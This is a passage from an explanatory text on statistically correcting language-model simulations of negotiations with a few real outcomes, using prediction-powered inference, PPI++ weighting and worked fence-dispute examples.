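Suppose a mediation service takes 220 fence disputes at random from a long list, and a lottery picks 20 of those pairs to bargain for real. The simulation runs on all 220. In the 200 disputes that nobody holds for real, it predicts 160 agreements, or 80%. The other 20 turn out like this:

| | Pair agreed | Pair didn't agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted agreement | 10 | 6 | 16 |
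| Simulation predicted no agreement | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The simulation predicted agreement in 16 of the 20 negotiations, but when they were held for real, 11 ended in agreement. Six predicted agreements failed (false positives) and one agreement was reached that the simulation hadn't predicted (a false negative), so it overstated the agreement rate by (6 − 1)/20, or 25 percentage points. Subtracting this from the simulated rate of 80% gives a corrected rate of 55%.

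In symbols, let *f* be 1 if the simulation predicts an agreement and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be 1 or 0 for what the pair really did. With *N* disputes that are only simulated and *n* held for real, the prediction-powered estimate is

(average of f over the N disputes) − (average of f − Y over the n disputes)

and its 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N )

Here the two terms under the root are 0.2875/20 and 0.16/200, so the interval is 55% plus or minus 24 points, or about 31% to 79%. The first term is 18 times the second. Simulating thousands more disputes would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring the error in only 20 negotiations.

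Using the real outcome where there is one and the simulated outcome elsewhere gives 171 agreements in 220 disputes, or 78%, which is nearly as wrong as the simulation alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that pooling results this way reduces the variance but can leave the model's bias in the result.

The correction doesn't require the simulation to be accurate, but it does require the real and simulated disputes to come from the same population. If a language model invented the 200 simulated disputes and made the neighbours more articulate than the ones on the list, the error measured in the 20 real disputes might not apply to the simulated ones. The simulation must also be independent of the 20 real results, so the designer can't use those results to choose a prompt.

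### Replacing the simulation with a coin

The 20 real negotiations would have given the same 55% without any simulation, since 11 of the 20 pairs agreed. Their interval would even have been slightly narrower, at 33% to 77%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

corrected rate = real rate + (simulated rate in the N disputes − simulated rate in the n disputes)

The simulation can help only by showing that the lottery drew an unusual set of disputes. If it had predicted agreement in 70% of the 20 but 80% of the 200, that would suggest the 20 were harder than average, and the correction would raise the real rate by 10 percentage points. In this example the simulated rate is 80% in both groups, so the correction leaves the real rate unchanged.

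When the simulation is weak, the difference between the two simulated rates is mostly due to chance, so the correction adds noise to the estimate. Replacing the simulation with a coin toss would widen the interval to plus or minus 32 points. A simulation that always predicts agreement would leave the estimate and its interval unchanged, because its two rates would always be equal.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, limit the damage by multiplying the difference in brackets by a weight, λ. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The method estimates the best weight from the data. For yes-or-no forecasts, the best weight works out as

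λ = (share of pairs agreeing when the simulation predicts agreement − share agreeing when it doesn't) / (1 + n/N)

Of the 16 pairs predicted to agree, 10 did (62.5%), as did one of the other four (25%). The best weight is the difference between these rates, 0.375, divided by 1.1, or about 0.34. The full correction does better than the real cases alone only when the best weight is above one half, so it did worse here.

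| Method | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 80% | 74% to 86% |
| Real and simulated results pooled | 78% | 72% to 83% |
| Real negotiations alone | 55% | 33% to 77% |
| Full correction | 55% | 31% to 79% |
| Correction weighted at 0.34 | 55% | 34% to 76% |

The first two intervals are the narrowest and the most misleading, because they treat simulated agreements as if they were real.

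Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe the weighted method as essentially never worse than using real data alone, but their guarantee is for large samples. With 20 negotiations, the weight is itself a rough estimate, and a bad estimate adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyzes this problem for normally distributed data. If the predictions are correlated with the outcomes, the method improves on real data alone only above some minimum number of real cases. If they are uncorrelated, it always does worse. So the last row of the table is probably a little optimistic.

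### What the simulation is worth in extra negotiations

Researchers often express the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of real cases that would give the same precision without a simulation. In the fence example, the weighted correction gives 20 real negotiations the precision of about 22.

Results with real data have been similarly modest. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat people as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as potentially informative extra observations. They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. They also cite Krsteski and colleagues (2025), who used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

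The gain depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with individual outcomes. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) suggest as a rough guide that a correlation above 0.3 gives a modest reduction in variance, above 0.5 a substantial one and above 0.7 a large one. With unlimited simulated cases and the best weight, a correlation of ρ gives *n* real cases the precision of n/(1 − ρ²), so 20 negotiations would give the precision of about 22, 27 or 39 at correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The fence simulation's correlation is 0.30.

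The digital twins in the 19 new studies are a closer comparison than GPT-4 in the survey experiments. The twins' correlation with individual answers averaged about 0.2, which would make 20 real negotiations as informative as 21 without simulations. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 can't be used this way, because it compares average effects in whole experiments.

A simulation also has to add something to what the researcher already knows. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model predicted which pupils would do better on an algebra exam, but the researchers already had each pupil's score on a similar earlier exam. The predictions raised the effective sample size by 3%. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) similarly reports that, in an experiment on a technology platform, a model's predictions added little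 to the users' earlier results on the same measure. The correction works with any forecast, including one based only on whether the two neighbours are on speaking terms. If that forecast predicts agreement as well as a five-agent simulation does, the researcher can skip the simulation.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic. They tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by policy area. In each of 1,000 trials, they took 5,000 bills labelled by a language model, revealed the human labels for 250, and estimated relationships such as how a bill's topic varies with its sponsor's party. Estimates from the model's labels alone were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased, and they were always more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels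 alone. As few as 125 human labels gave similar results.

But sorting bills is much easier than predicting the outcome of a negotiation. Trained readers mostly agree on whether a bill is about health, and the answer is in the text. Two neighbours with the same brief may reach different deals, and a simulation can't predict whatever part of the outcome depends on mood or luck. Ludwig and colleagues' result is good evidence that the statistical method works, but weaker evidence that a simulated negotiation is accurate enough to benefit from it.

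Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias reliably might be just as happy using the human data alone. For a cheap survey, the answer will often be yes. Negotiations may be different because each one requires a mediator and two willing neighbours. If a real negotiation costs $500 and 200 simulated ones cost $20 in total, simulations that add as much precision as two real negotiations provide $1,000 worth of data for $20, though the interval is still about 40 points wide.

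The correction also makes the estimate depend less on the choice of model or prompt, and this may matter more than precision. Ludwig and colleagues had five language models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and found that changing the model or the prompt could reverse the estimated relationship with share prices. Design choices also mattered in Andric's simulation, where agents almost never agreed without notebooks and usually agreed when they had them. After correction, every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity. If one version of a simulation predicted no agreements in the fence disputes and another predicted agreement in all of them, correcting either would give 55%. A designer would therefore gain nothing by choosing the prompt that gives the preferred answer, provided that the choice doesn't depend on the 20 real results.

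### Ninety per cent accurate and still wrong

Subtracting one average error from every simulated result works for an overall rate, but it can fail when the question is about a difference, such as whether mediators help neighbours agree.

Suppose 500 pairs have a mediator and 500 don't, and in truth half of each group would agree. A simulation predicts the outcome correctly for 90% of the pairs in each group. With a mediator, all its errors are pairs it predicts would agree but who wouldn't, so it predicts agreement for 60%. Without one, all its errors go the other way, so it predicts 40%. The errors cancel out across the two groups, so the overall predicted rate of 50% is correct, but the simulation shows mediators raising the agreement rate by 20 percentage points when they have no effect.

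Its 95% interval for the improvement runs from 14 to 26 points, which excludes the true value of zero. Simulating ten times as many disputes would narrow the interval to between 18 and 22 points. It would still be centered on the wrong value, because extra cases reduce the random error but not the bias.

The same problem caused the earlier result, in which labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the truth only about 40% of the time. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) got that result using artificial data in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, so they knew the true answer.

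The researcher can correct this by measuring the error separately in each group. Among the real negotiations, the simulation would be about 10 points too high with a mediator and 10 points too low without one. Subtracting each group's error from its simulated figure gives 50% for both. For a variable with many values, such as the cost of the fence, Ludwig and colleagues regress the errors on that variable in the real cases and subtract the resulting slope from the simulated one. Either way, the researcher has to decide which differences matter and hold enough real negotiations to measure the errors for each. Splitting 20 negotiations between two groups leaves only ten for each correction.

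Calibration can also help test the effect of changing a condition, such as whether neighbours have a tight deadline or plenty of time. A real pair can bargain afresh only once, but a simulation can run the same pair under both deadlines. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, the paper behind van Loon and Kanopka's software, includes methods that use both predictions. Suppose the share of real pairs choosing design P falls by 40 points when they have more time, while the simulation predicts a fall of 35 for the same pairs. If the simulation predicts a fall of 33 points in 500 other disputes, adding the 5-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 38. Running each simulated pair twice removes much of the variation between pairs, because a pair that likes P under one deadline will tend to like it under the other.

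A better method doesn't always give a better answer. In van Loon and Kanopka's demonstration, 200 invented people take part in an experiment with a true effect of 0.3. Their data alone give an estimate of 0.50, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.76. The recommended correction gives 0.18, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.37. Both intervals contain the true effect and the second is narrower, but only the first would lead a researcher to conclude that there was any effect.

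### A rate is not an agreement

The corrected 55% applies to fence disputes like those on the list. It doesn't identify which of the 200 pairs would agree. The 25-point correction can't be applied to a single forecast, because it would turn a predicted agreement into 0.75 of an agreement and a predicted failure into −0.25.

The real cases do allow a cautious forecast for one pair. Of the 16 pairs that the simulation predicted would agree, 10 did, so another pair from the list with the same prediction has perhaps a 62.5% chance of agreeing, with a Wilson interval of 39% to 82%. The guarantee for the corrected rate doesn't cover this forecast. Egami and colleagues likewise distinguish estimating patterns across many documents from classifying any one of them correctly.

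The correction also cannot supply the terms of a particular agreement. A researcher could use it to estimate what share of pairs would choose design Q, or how much the second neighbour pays on average. But a corrected average of $750 could mean that half the pairs settled on $500 and half on $1,000. The average therefore cannot show what Hank's neighbour would have accepted for his flower, however many other people's negotiations it includes.

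### Cases with no chance of being drawn

Egami and colleagues' method requires the researcher to know each case's chance of selection for human checking, and every chance must be above zero. In its simplest form, it replaces each simulated result with

f + (R/π)(Y − f)

where *R* is 1 if the pair bargained for real and 0 otherwise, and π is the pair's chance of selection. In the fence example π is 20/220, so each real negotiation's error counts 11 times, once for itself and ten times for disputes that nobody held. Averaging over all 220 disputes gives 55% again. The chances don't have to be equal. If hostile pairs have a 1 in 5 chance and friendly pairs 1 in 20, each hostile pair's error counts 5 times and each friendly pair's 20 times.

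The formula divides by π, which is zero for the residents of 2200, and better statistics can't fix that. Pairs who refuse to bargain cause a milder version of the same problem. The lottery can pick them, but they never produce a result, so their real chance of supplying one is unknown and may be zero.

Some methods relax the requirement that the real and simulated cases come from the same population. Hullman and colleagues describe one by Guerdan and colleagues (2025), which stays valid if the researcher correctly models either how the two groups differ or how the outcomes arise. It could help a researcher whose volunteers are friendlier than most neighbours, as long as some hostile pairs also took part, but not one whose sample is missing a whole type of case. Manning and Horton say that without a correct causal model, no statistical procedure can guarantee performance in arbitrary new environments.

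The measured error applies only to conditions like those of the real negotiations, just as it applies only to people like those who took part. If the 20 pairs bargained for an hour with ordinary knowledge of their fences, 25 points is the simulation's error for hour-long talks between ordinarily informed people. Its error for talks with perfect information and unlimited time might be 5 points or 40, so subtracting 25 from a simulation of those talks would produce a precise-looking but unsupported number.

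Statisticians can sometimes use two flawed measurements to correct each other if their errors are independent. Ludwig and colleagues reject using several prompts or language models this way when real results are unavailable, because neither different prompts nor different models make independent errors.

They suggest first deciding whether the answer could be measured, even in principle, in a way the researcher would trust. The two neighbours can hold real talks if the researcher is willing to pay for them. No such measurement is possible for the council and the residents of 2200, so if six prompts out of ten lead the simulated residents to accept the reservoir, the 60% is only the share of prompts that produced acceptance, not an estimate of how likely the real residents would be to accept it.
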